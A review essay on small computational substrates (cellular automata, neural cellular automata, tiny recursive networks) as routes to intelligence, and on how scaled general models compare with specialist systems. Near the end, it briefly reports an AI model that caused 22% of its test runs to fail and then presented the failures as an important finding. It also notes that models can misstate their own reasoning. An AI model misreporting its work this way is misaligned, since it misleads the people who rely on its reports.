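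On a scale from 0 (no discrimination between food and poison) to 1 (perfect discrimination), the network scored 0.822 and the substrate 0.714. This means about one in eleven of the items the network's agents collected was poison, compared with one in seven for the substrate's agents. The network also needed 260 generations of evolution, while the substrate had 510. In a simpler version with no poison, the network collected 146 items per trial and the substrate 133.

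The substrate developed a readable memory in one cell next to the reward input, which stayed near 3 after food and near 1 after poison. When the cell's value was high, the agent chased items, and when it was low, the agent turned on the spot. But the value also faded during long stretches without food, and the agent could then keep turning indefinitely. The network had a similar problem and could stop moving for good after tasting poison. In both cases, the agent might never taste another item, so it couldn't find out that the poison phase had ended.

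### A new model for each task

Most of these results come from single runs. EM43 had eight runs for four of its functions and two for the others, but each control result comes from one run that Bocchese and colleagues considered representative. A run of the food-and-poison task took a few days on a laptop. Another pair of runs might widen the gap between the network and the substrate or reverse it.

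The experiments also didn't test latent universality. EM43's rule and program were trained together for each function, and even the input locations on the food-task grid were evolved, so both systems are better described as very small task-specific models. The Game of Life experiment kept the rule fixed, but the researchers don't know whether their interface gives access to the rule's universality.

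They propose a more direct test. They would first use evolution to search for one rule that works across many tasks, with a separate program for each task. They would then freeze that rule and search only for programs that solve new, increasingly difficult tasks. A medium that passed would have some claim to generality, which no current medium has.

### Neural cellular automata

Neural cellular automata avoid part of the search problem because developers can train them with gradients. This works because the update rule is a small neural network and each cell holds a list of numbers instead of a colour. In 2020, Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues trained automata to grow a picture from a single cell, and some could regrow parts that the researchers had cut away.

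The Neural GPU, a related design by Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever, can also multiply. It applies a small local network repeatedly to a grid of numbers. Bocchese and colleagues report that it trained on binary numbers of up to 20 digits and then worked on numbers of 2,000 digits. EM43's failure at multiplication therefore probably isn't due to a general weakness of local rules.

Researchers have since tried neural cellular automata on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet devised to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and has two attempts to apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers are of little use.

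In *ARC-NCA*, Guichard, Reimers and colleagues (2025) trained an automaton from scratch for each puzzle, using only that puzzle's two or three examples. The automaton can't resize its grid, so they began with the 262 puzzles in the public evaluation set whose output grid is the same size as the input. A standard neural cellular automaton solved 10.7% of them. The best of several versions modified for these puzzles solved 12.9%, and a larger version of that one solved 16.1%. When the researchers padded every grid to the maximum size so that the automaton could attempt the other puzzles, it still solved 16%.

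One of the solved puzzles has lines that cross to form closed areas in the middle and open areas around them, and the two kinds need different colours. Each cell gets information only from its neighbours, so it can't directly detect whether its area is closed. The automaton first spread green through the whole grid, then changed the colour of the cells enclosed by lines. Some other attempts narrowly failed, including one that reached the exact answer and then settled into a stable pattern with one wrong pixel. Counting such near misses would raise the padded version's score from 16% to 27%.

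Faldor and Cully (2024), in *CAX*, tested a neural cellular automaton on a simpler set of puzzles that use a single row of cells. It beat GPT-4 at moving and copying patterns and at removing noise, but struggled when the answer depended on whether a number was odd or on which of two objects was larger. These automata seem better at spatial transformations than at more abstract comparisons, although EM43 handled odd and even numbers once an interface turned them into distances.

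Guichard and colleagues compare their automata, which cost between 0.03 and 0.07 cents per puzzle, with GPT-4.5, which scored 10.3% at 29 cents per puzzle. The comparison is too generous to the automata because GPT-4.5 was tested on a different, private set of puzzles, and its cost is a commercial price, while theirs covers only the electricity for a graphics card. GPT-4.5 was also a weak baseline by then. Guichard and colleagues note that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 53% at a medium setting and 87.5% when it used an enormous amount of computing.

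### Small recursive networks and the current leaders

Two other small systems did much better than ARC-NCA. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from Guan Wang and colleagues, has 27 million parameters and passes information back and forth between a fast network and a slow one. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has only 7 million and uses a single network that repeatedly revises its answer. The TRM paper won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025. Neither system starts from a pretrained language model. Both train on about a thousand puzzles and many altered copies of them, so they can learn patterns that recur across puzzles, which an automaton trained from scratch on each puzzle can't do. HRM and TRM both apply a small network many times, but they can relate distant parts of a grid directly, so they lack the locality of a cellular automaton.

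It isn't clear how much the recursion contributes. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the training puzzles and the examples in the evaluation puzzles. It scored about the same as TRM and HRM without their special designs. The 67 cents covers the whole public set of 400 puzzles, or about 0.17 cents each. The transformer solved nearly three times as many of these puzzles as ARC-NCA, for a little over twice the cost per puzzle.

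ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to the original puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles at 20 cents each. A year later, four teams passed 85%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. All the winning systems can run without an internet connection. Small models have improved too. One with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) scored 87.22% on that leaderboard with a compressed version of an open 176-billion-parameter language model.

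| System | Parameters | Main training material | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-NCA, larger version | tens of thousands (estimated from its layers) | two or three examples from the puzzle | 16% | – |
| HRM | 27 million | about 1,000 puzzles, with altered copies | 40% | 5% |
| TRM | 7 million | about 1,000 puzzles, with altered copies | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | small | about 1,000 puzzles | 44% | 7% |
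| 2026 model trained from scratch | 76 million | – | – | 36% |
| Frieder's agents | 176 billion before compression | large-scale pretraining, then practice as agents | – | 87% |

The test sets differ, so small gaps in this table mean little. That difference is less likely to explain the large gap between the systems that start from scratch and the one with a large pretrained model.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that have no stated rules or goal. A player has to explore, guess the goal, and finish in about as few moves as a person would need. ARC-NCA's training method can't be used here because it needs examples of correct answers, which the games don't provide. The best verified score by a frontier model rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.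 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by September, in a test that cost $26,000.

Faisal reports that in December, Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard conditions with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under those conditions, and 100% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The best offline system in the competition scored 72.56%. No small substrate has achieved anything comparable yet. The foraging agents of Bocchese and colleagues also had to learn from the consequences of their actions, but they only had to tell two situations apart, and both had already occurred during their evolution.

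### Parameters per step

Bocchese and colleagues put a number on their conjecture about small rules that run for many steps. They divide the size of a model, in bits, by the average number of times it applies its update rule before answering:

```
q = size of the model / number of steps
```

EM43 has 140 bits and takes at least 28 steps to reduce 30 to its remainder, so its q on that input is at most 5 bits per step. A feed-forward network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, which produces its output in a single pass, has a q of about 10^11 bits per step. A low q should help generalisation because it leaves little room to store the examples, but it should also make training harder.

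Scattered results support both halves of the conjecture. For one half, EM43 and the Neural GPU both extrapolated far beyond their training data, and TRM did better than HRM with about a quarter of the parameters. For the other, the Game of Life was hard to search, and the recurrent network in the food task learned faster than the substrate. The network had 129 numbers and made one update per decision, while the substrate had 163 numbers and made two to ten updates, so the network had the higher ratio, at 129 numbers per update against 16 to 82. But these systems also differ in their media, interfaces and training methods, and none of the experiments varied q alone.

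Wolfram's automaton with a lifetime of 40 is a problem for both halves of this claim. Its table holds about 43 bits and the automaton runs for 40 steps, so its q is close to 1, lower than EM43's on an input of 30. Yet simple mutation found many such tables, none with any visible regularity. A low q evidently isn't enough to produce a general method when the task doesn't require one, and it doesn't always make the search hard.

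Another problem is that the ratio q combines the size of the model and the number of steps, which probably need separate treatment. A language model that writes 10,000 words of reasoning before it answers has a much lower q than one that answers at once, but it can store just as many facts in its weights. The extra steps may well help it generalise, as Bocchese and colleagues expect, but not because it has less room to memorise.

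The strongest ARC systems suggest a way to find a short rule without random mutation. For ARC-AGI-2, Frieder's agents write small programs, run them on the examples and revise their answers. The program that solves a puzzle can be short and apply the same operation many times, much like EM43's colour table. However, a very large model that has already learned a great deal about programs and patterns searches for the program.

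## Combining substrates with large neural networks

Large models can write short programs, as Frieder's agents do. They can also pick out interesting substrates or propose changes for an evolutionary search to test. Substrates can in turn produce data for training large networks.

### Automata as training data

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) asked in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* whether a network could learn anything useful from data with no intelligence behind it. For each of many rules in the simple family of cellular automata that includes Rule 110, they trained a separate copy of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict how the row would change. They then froze each model's internal layers and trained new input and output layers on easy and hard puzzles about changing shapes, and on predicting moves in strong players' chess games.

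Models trained on uniform or repetitive rules did worst on average. Rules that produce complex local structures, such as Rule 110, gave the best results in chess, while some chaotic rules did poorly on both chess and the hard puzzles. Most models eventually solved the puzzles almost perfectly, so they differed there in how fast they learned. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity". The experiment doesn't show this, because the new layers still had to learn from examples of each task, including thousands of moves by human experts.

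In March 2026, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tried the idea on models that go on to learn language. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Fill a small neural network with random weights and use it as an update rule. Nobody trains this network.
2. Apply the rule repeatedly to a random grid of 12 by 12 cells, each with one of ten values.
3. Compress the history of the grid with gzip, a common file-compression program, and discard it if it shrinks to half its size or less.
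4. Turn the history into tokens and train a transformer to predict each one from those before it.
5. Give the transformer new input and output layers and train it on text in the usual way.

To make the tokens, they cut each grid into 36 blocks of 2 by 2 cells. Four cells with ten possible values allow 10,000 different blocks, so each block becomes a number below 10,000:

```
3 0
7 1     →     3 + 0×10 + 7×100 + 1×1000  =  token 1703
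```

Each grid's 36 tokens go in order between two markers, followed by the next grid, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens holds about 53 grids. Every sequence has a new random rule, so the transformer can't rely on memorising rules and has to infer the current one from earlier grids in the sequence.

Lee and colleagues used 164 million automaton tokens and measured the effect by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Lower is better. For models with 1.6 billion parameters, the results were:

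| Text used afterwards | Perplexity without automata | Perplexity with automata | Reduction | Rules that helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 14.66 | 13.82 | 5.7% | complex (histories compress to over 50%) |
| Mathematics | 8.11 | 7.70 | 5.1% | complex |
| Code | 1.92 | 1.84 | 4.2% | intermediate (30–40%) |

The best rules roughly matched the text in compressibility. Web pages and mathematics compress to 60–70% of their original size, while code compresses to 32%. But gzip is a crude measure of complexity. *Frequency-Histogram Coarse Graining in Elementary Cellular Automata and 2D CA* (Jain and Nichele, 2023) points out that chaotic states compress least, and that complex local patterns fall somewhere in the middle. A filter that keeps whatever compresses badly will therefore also keep many chaotic states.

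The gains appeared in models from 400 million to 3 billion parameters and were mostly between 4% and 6%, although the best 400-million-parameter model gained 8.6%. Models first trained on automata also reached the ordinary models' final perplexity up to 1.6 times faster. They ended with 5% lower perplexity than models first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of natural language, even though that was about ten times as much preliminary data. All of these models still went through the main training on text, so the result doesn't show that automata can replace text.

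Gains on reasoning tests were less consistent. With automata, the share of school mathematics problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the score with a single attempt fell from 15.4% to 15.0%.

### What the language model keeps

Lee and colleagues reset different parts of the transformer after the automaton phase to find out which ones carried the benefit. Resetting the attention layers, which let a model use earlier tokens, reduced the benefit most. The layers that process each token separately were less useful, and keeping their weights from the automaton phase even hurt performance on web pages. Some attention units match the current pattern to an earlier occurrence, which can help a model continue a pattern it has seen only once. After the automaton phase, the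 models had 22 times as many of these units as networks with random weights.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, similarly conclude that a preliminary phase on synthetic data helps by teaching models to retrieve information over long distances. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens from each of four text mixtures. A preliminary phase on automata raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.2 points, and one on matching brackets raised it by 1.3, but one on removing duplicates from a list lowered it by 7.2. To match a bracket or predict a cell, the model has to find one particular earlier position, but to remove duplicates it only needs a running record of what has appeared. Their largest runs, with up to 7 billion parameters or 100 billion tokens, also showed gains but used only brackets.

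Much of the gain may come from how the ordinary models were set up. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and found a 5.4% improvement. They then reduced one setting, the spread of the random numbers that represent tokens when training starts. The ordinary model improved by 9.0%, and the advantage of the automata disappeared. They did not readjust the amount of automaton data for the new setting, so this experiment alone can't rule out a smaller benefit.

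In further experiments, they did adjust the settings for each method. Adding the automaton phase to normal training helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. When both methods used the same total compute, training with automata never beat training on text alone, even when the text was the same 100 million tokens repeated many times. The models also began to get worse at predicting automata as soon as training on text began.

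Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the starting numbers fixed, so their result doesn't resolve this objection. However, they measured benchmark scores, while Stern and colleagues relied mainly on text prediction, and a narrow retrieval skill could affect one more than the other. Automata may still be an easy way to supplement scarce text, but there is little evidence so far that they would help train a leading model.

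Even a large and lasting gain would be evidence about the transformer rather than the automaton. The automaton follows a random rule and learns nothing, and the researchers select its histories only by how well they compress. Bracket matching, which nobody regards as a candidate for general intelligence, works about as well. These experiments support the view that large networks can learn general skills from meaningless patterns, but they give no reason to expect intelligence to arise in the automaton itself.

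### Large models as judges of simulated worlds

Growing intelligence in a substrate requires choosing the substrate's rule, and few rules produce anything interesting. Researchers have mostly chosen rules by intuition and by watching simulations. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a pretrained network to evaluate the simulations instead. Their method, ASAL, mainly uses CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of images and captions from the internet. CLIP converts images and phrases into lists of numbers, which are similar when an image and a phrase match.

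ASAL can search for a simulation that comes to resemble a written description, such as "a caterpillar". It can also collect simulations that look as different from one another as possible, or look for one that keeps producing new sights. For the last of these, it compares each frame with all the earlier ones:

```
novelty of a frame = 1 − (its similarity to the most similar earlier frame)
```

Kumar and colleagues applied this score to every rule of the same type as the Game of Life. Each rule specifies whether a live or dead cell will be alive at the next step for each number of live neighbours from zero to eight. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices and therefore 262,144 possible rules, few enough to test them all. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%, which is reassuring because people have found it interesting for decades, but up to 13,000 other rules could have scored higher. Nobody knows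 how many of those can support universal computation, and the score doesn't measure that. A simulation could keep producing images that CLIP represents as new without processing information in any useful way.

The target search has the same weakness. Given the descriptions "one cell" and then "two cells", it found a neural cellular automaton in which one blob becomes two. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a rule that enables self-replication. But the search only had to produce images that matched each description at the right time, while Cotler and colleagues' definition of replication also requires the number of copies to keep growing.

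Another experiment shows why the search isn't easy even with a good way of scoring the results. Kumar and colleagues took two sets of parameters for Boids, a simulation of flocking birds, and gradually changed one set into the other. The simulations in between looked disordered and resembled neither original. Better scoring can't remove this difficulty, which evolutionary search also had with the gliders in the Game of Life.

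People still had to write the descriptions in ASAL. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) added a second model that proposes the next target from a video of the current simulation. They ran it for eight rounds from each of nine starting descriptions in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. When each round aimed only at the newest target, the novelty score rose by an average of 0.009, to around 0.05. When each round had to match the whole sequence of targets so far, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. In one run starting from "a flower", the model proposed "fragment" four times in a row.

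*TerraLingua* (2026), discussed below, raises the more basic objection that such searches fix in advance what counts as interesting, so novelty can't emerge on its own terms. CLIP's standards come from pictures people put on the internet, so it might overlook a form of organisation that looks like nothing in its training data. People searching for new kinds of intelligence would most want to find such a form.

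*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models with people, using Picbreeder. On the original website, visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from random variations, and could continue from pictures that others had published. Earle and colleagues rebuilt it with models in place of the visitors and gave them no target. People's pictures were more varied than the models'. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and a car, while a comparable lineage from the models went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and a car.

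With the default settings, the models' collection was barely more visually varied than one made by random choices (0.614 against 0.612), although it contained more recognisable objects. Giving the models 1,000 different personalities raised the figure to 0.665, but it also let more nondescript and noisy images spread. A pretrained model can evidently identify things that people would recognise, but it isn't yet a good replacement for human curiosity.

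### Large models inside the evolutionary loop

A large model can also replace random mutation. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, starts with a computer program and an automatic test that scores it. It gives language models some of the best programs so far, and they generate changes to the code. It then runs and scores each new program and keeps the promising ones as a basis for later changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied repeatedly. It also sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which AlphaEvolve itself uses.

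The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies the same method to the software that proposes the changes. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine was a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The newer system tests the change instead. It begins with a coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that gives it tools and instructions. The agent examines its own failures, edits that software and produces a new agent, which attempts a set of programming problems. The system keeps many of the agents in an archive, including mediocre ones, because a weak agent may have a useful descendant. On a benchmark of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%.

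Clune worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose improvements can make it better at producing further improvements. This is the main feature he wanted from an AI-generating algorithm. The system covers only part of his plan, because the underlying language model stayed the same throughout and people supplied the programming problems. It also starts from a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing and code. Clune's plan allowed such ready-made materials, but a system that starts with them does not give people who hoped to see intelligence arise from simple matter what they wanted.

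Using a language model to suggest changes to programs makes an evolutionary search much shorter, because the model's training data share so much information with the programs it has to improve. Even suggestions that don't improve a program are more likely than random changes to leave it working, so selection has more to choose from. Earle and colleagues note that language models have had considerable success in this role. But much of that success comes from what the model learned before the search began, so it doesn't show how far evolution would get in a substrate that starts with nothing.

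Both systems still depend on automatic testing, so they work in areas where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics and programming.

### Groups of agents as a substrate

In ASAL, a large model observes a simulated world from outside. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) contrasts this with worlds that the models inhabit. Najarro and colleagues treat such populations as a substrate for artificial life. They define each unit as a pretrained language model with a lasting memory, access to tools and skills that the whole group can add to, and the freedom to act without a prompt or to ignore one. The units communicate in ordinary language within a shared, persistent environment.

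In *TerraLingua*, agents have limited resources and finite lives. An agent's knowledge survives its death only if the agent has told others or left something behind in the environment. A separate agent, the "AI Anthropologist", records how the society develops. *OpenLife* (2026) runs its agents in the open world instead of a simulation and gives them no numerical reward. It reports that the agents rewrote their own identities and adapted to a hostile environment. The paper thanks seven of them by name in its acknowledgements, though the human authors take responsibility for the claims.

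Najarro and colleagues argue that language models are attractive mainly because they are both complex and readable. A cell in an automaton is easy to understand but can do very little, whereas a language model is extremely complicated, but researchers can still read its messages and ask it why it acted. Models can give misleading accounts of their own reasoning, so Najarro and colleagues recommend checking these answers against behaviour, internal activity and the traces that agents leave behind.

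They present these groups as a complement to simpler substrates. In many of the systems they review, the models hardly change, while the shared conventions, tools and memories around them develop. This resembles cultural evolution more than biological evolution, and it could make a group more capable than any of its members.

The agents' training also makes it hard to tell what has emerged. Human writing is full of accounts of norms, alliances and hierarchies, so agents that form a hierarchy may be reproducing what they learned from it. One of Najarro and colleagues' requirements for a good substrate is that researchers can distinguish emergent results from artefacts of the set-up. Repeating an experiment with a different language model would help rule out quirks of one model, but most of these models learned from much of the same human text.

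## Scaled general-purpose models compared with specialist models

Researchers have used large models for several tasks in substrate research that nobody trained them for, from judging simulations to proposing changes to code. That flexibility comes from scaling, which any new route to general intelligence has to compete with. Comparison with specialist systems is a demanding test of scaling, because their designers can choose the data, architecture and search method to suit a single task.

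### What scaling predicts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of 1.95 and a perplexity of 7.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

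```
loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28
```

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is constant because text is partly unpredictable. For the team's model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.94. Making both N and D ten times larger would take about 100 times as much computing and lower the predicted loss to 1.81. Other researchers later corrected the constants but kept the formula's structure. The returns diminish, but regularly enough that a developer can forecast a large model's loss from those of smaller models.

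The formula doesn't predict which skills a model will have at a given loss. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. The formula doesn't cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for success.

Laboratories rarely publish pretraining loss figures, but in November 2026 OpenAI released them for 13 of its models, measured on material from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Anthropic published its own curve in December. The shapes of the two curves can be compared but their heights cannot, because each company uses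 its own data and units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI merges nearly 40 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is harder than averaging scores, because few models have taken every test and some tests are much harder than others. The method estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark at the same time, using a curve like this one:

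```
expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))
```

The number *a* sets how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and *a* = 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 27%, one at 160 should score 50%, and one at 174 should score 80%. The statistical fit finds the capabilities and difficulties that best match all the known scores.

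The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch re-estimates all the scores as new results come in, which can move earlier ones by a few points.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Its lead over GPT-5 is larger than GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Models without this feature improved by about 6 points a year. Extending the faster trend from the first reasoning model, which scored 137, gives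 about 167 for November 2026, so Fable 5.2 scored about 7 points above the trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is just one data point.

The index tracks scores against release dates rather than computing power, so this trend doesn't directly measure scaling. Between September 2024 and December 2025, the best score on the index rose from 137 to 155, while OpenAI's pretraining loss kept falling at the same slow rate as before. Most of the improvement in that period must have come from something pretraining loss doesn't capture, and reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are the obvious candidates. Epoch AI also found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability, and that reasoning models drove the acceleration. Developers did scale these newer methods, but Hoffmann's formula doesn't describe them.

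### Programming contests

OpenAI directly compared general and specialised methods in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). To make the specialist, o1-ioi, the researchers gave the general model o1 extra reinforcement learning on programming, then designed a strategy by hand for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 programs, grouped those that produced the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs.

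The later model o3 used no strategy designed for the contest. It wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 that took the most reasoning.

| Model | Contest strategy | Rating on Codeforces, a contest site | Score at the 2024 olympiad, 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | none | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi | designed by hand | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | none | 2724 | 396 |

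A gold medal took about 360 points. The specialist, o1-ioi, also reached that level, but only when the researchers let it submit 10,000 programs per problem. o3 had learned to do some of the checking that people had built into o1-ioi. On some problems, it wrote both a fast program and a slow, simple one, then compared their answers.

Comparing o3 with o1-ioi doesn't isolate the effect of the hand-built strategy, because o3 was also a newer model trained with much more reinforcement learning. The strategy raised o1-ioi's rating by about 400 points and might have helped o3 too. But general progress soon added more than the strategy had. In September 2025, OpenAI's general-purpose models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11.

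### Mathematics

The same change took a year at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialist systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. The two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

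In 2025 an advanced version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental model from OpenAI each solved five problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language within the contest's limit of four and a half hours per session. Google had given Gemini good solutions to learn from and some general hints about olympiad problems, so its system was not completely general. Specialist systems also kept improving, and one from Harmonic, a company that builds systems for formal proof, reached gold-medal level that year.

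Contest problems are short and have known solutions. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems, some at research level. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier as recently as early 2026, while Fable 5 scored 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

Open problems are a better test because no one knows the answers in advance. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven.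 The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts had computer-checkable proof code.

One in eleven is a better result here than it would be in an exam, because mathematicians had left these problems unsolved. The breadth is also hard to match with specialist systems. AlphaGeometry 2 works only on geometry, and an evolutionary system such as AlphaEvolve needs someone to write an automatic test for each problem.

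### Chess, proteins and weather

Chess engines almost certainly still play better than general language models. Stockfish has a rating above 3,600 on computer chess lists. In August 2025, o3 won a chess tournament for general language models held by the data-science site Kaggle. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, guessed that o3 played at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. General models have since become much better at some games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the October *Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The gap in chess may have narrowed too, but it was very large, at about 2,400 rating points.

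The architecture of language models does not prevent them from playing strong chess. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on ten million games annotated by Stockfish. It reached grandmaster strength in fast games against people without looking ahead through possible moves. General models use the same kind of architecture, but their training has not focused on chess, and they lack an engine's ability to examine millions of positions a second.

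AlphaFold 2, another specialist model, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It compares the sequence with related ones from other species, because two amino acids that change together over evolution often touch in the folded protein. It has only about 93 million parameters, far fewer than a leading language model. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised tools like AlphaFold. But they use language models for reading the literature, writing and coding, so the two kinds of system mostly do different jobs.

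Weather forecasting has moved from physics simulations towards trained networks, which are also specialists. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in December 2024, beat the leading European ensemble forecast on 97% of 1,320 measures. Microsoft trained Aurora, a somewhat more general model, on many kinds of weather and climate data, then adapted it to predict air pollution, ocean waves and tropical cyclone paths. A language model could help run such a system or explain its forecast, but predicting millions of numbers on a global grid is a very different task from continuing a text.

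General models have overtaken specialists mainly on tasks where people can write the problem as text or code and check the answer. Reinforcement learning also works best on these tasks, because a program that passes its tests or a proof that compiles gives a clear reward. Specialists remain ahead where the data come in another form or where solving the task depends mostly on fast, narrow search. They can lose that lead, as they have in olympiad geometry since 2024.

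Specialist models also depend on scaling. In a report for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extrapolated the growth of computing, power and data to 2030 and estimated the effect on molecular biology and weather prediction as well as on software and mathematics. Specialist fields look like the more realistic place for small substrates to compete. The substrates trained so far are task-specific models, and a small local rule could in principle win a narrow task on cost. But it would have to beat systems like AlphaFold or Stockfish, which people built with decades of knowledge about proteins and chess.

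### Where general models still fall short

General models score highly on benchmarks but do not yet do employees' work reliably. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of six models on 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff judged each result by the requirements they would set for a colleague, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

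The models may have met the easier requirements, so they weren't necessarily two-thirds of the way to automation. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and included so much information that the chart was hard to read. The models did better on well-defined work, and Epoch dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

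In a second round in November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the capabilities index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stay with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. The 11 tasks came from one organisation and were marked by the people who normally do them, so the exact scores matter less than the 17-point gap, which the index doesn't show.

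The index also hides differences between subjects. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate scores and put GPT-6 Astra at 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but well behind people at many tasks. A harder benchmark reveals more of these gaps. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested models in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and the best model scored 12%. They designed the test to be very difficult, so 12% can't be compared with an ordinary exam mark.

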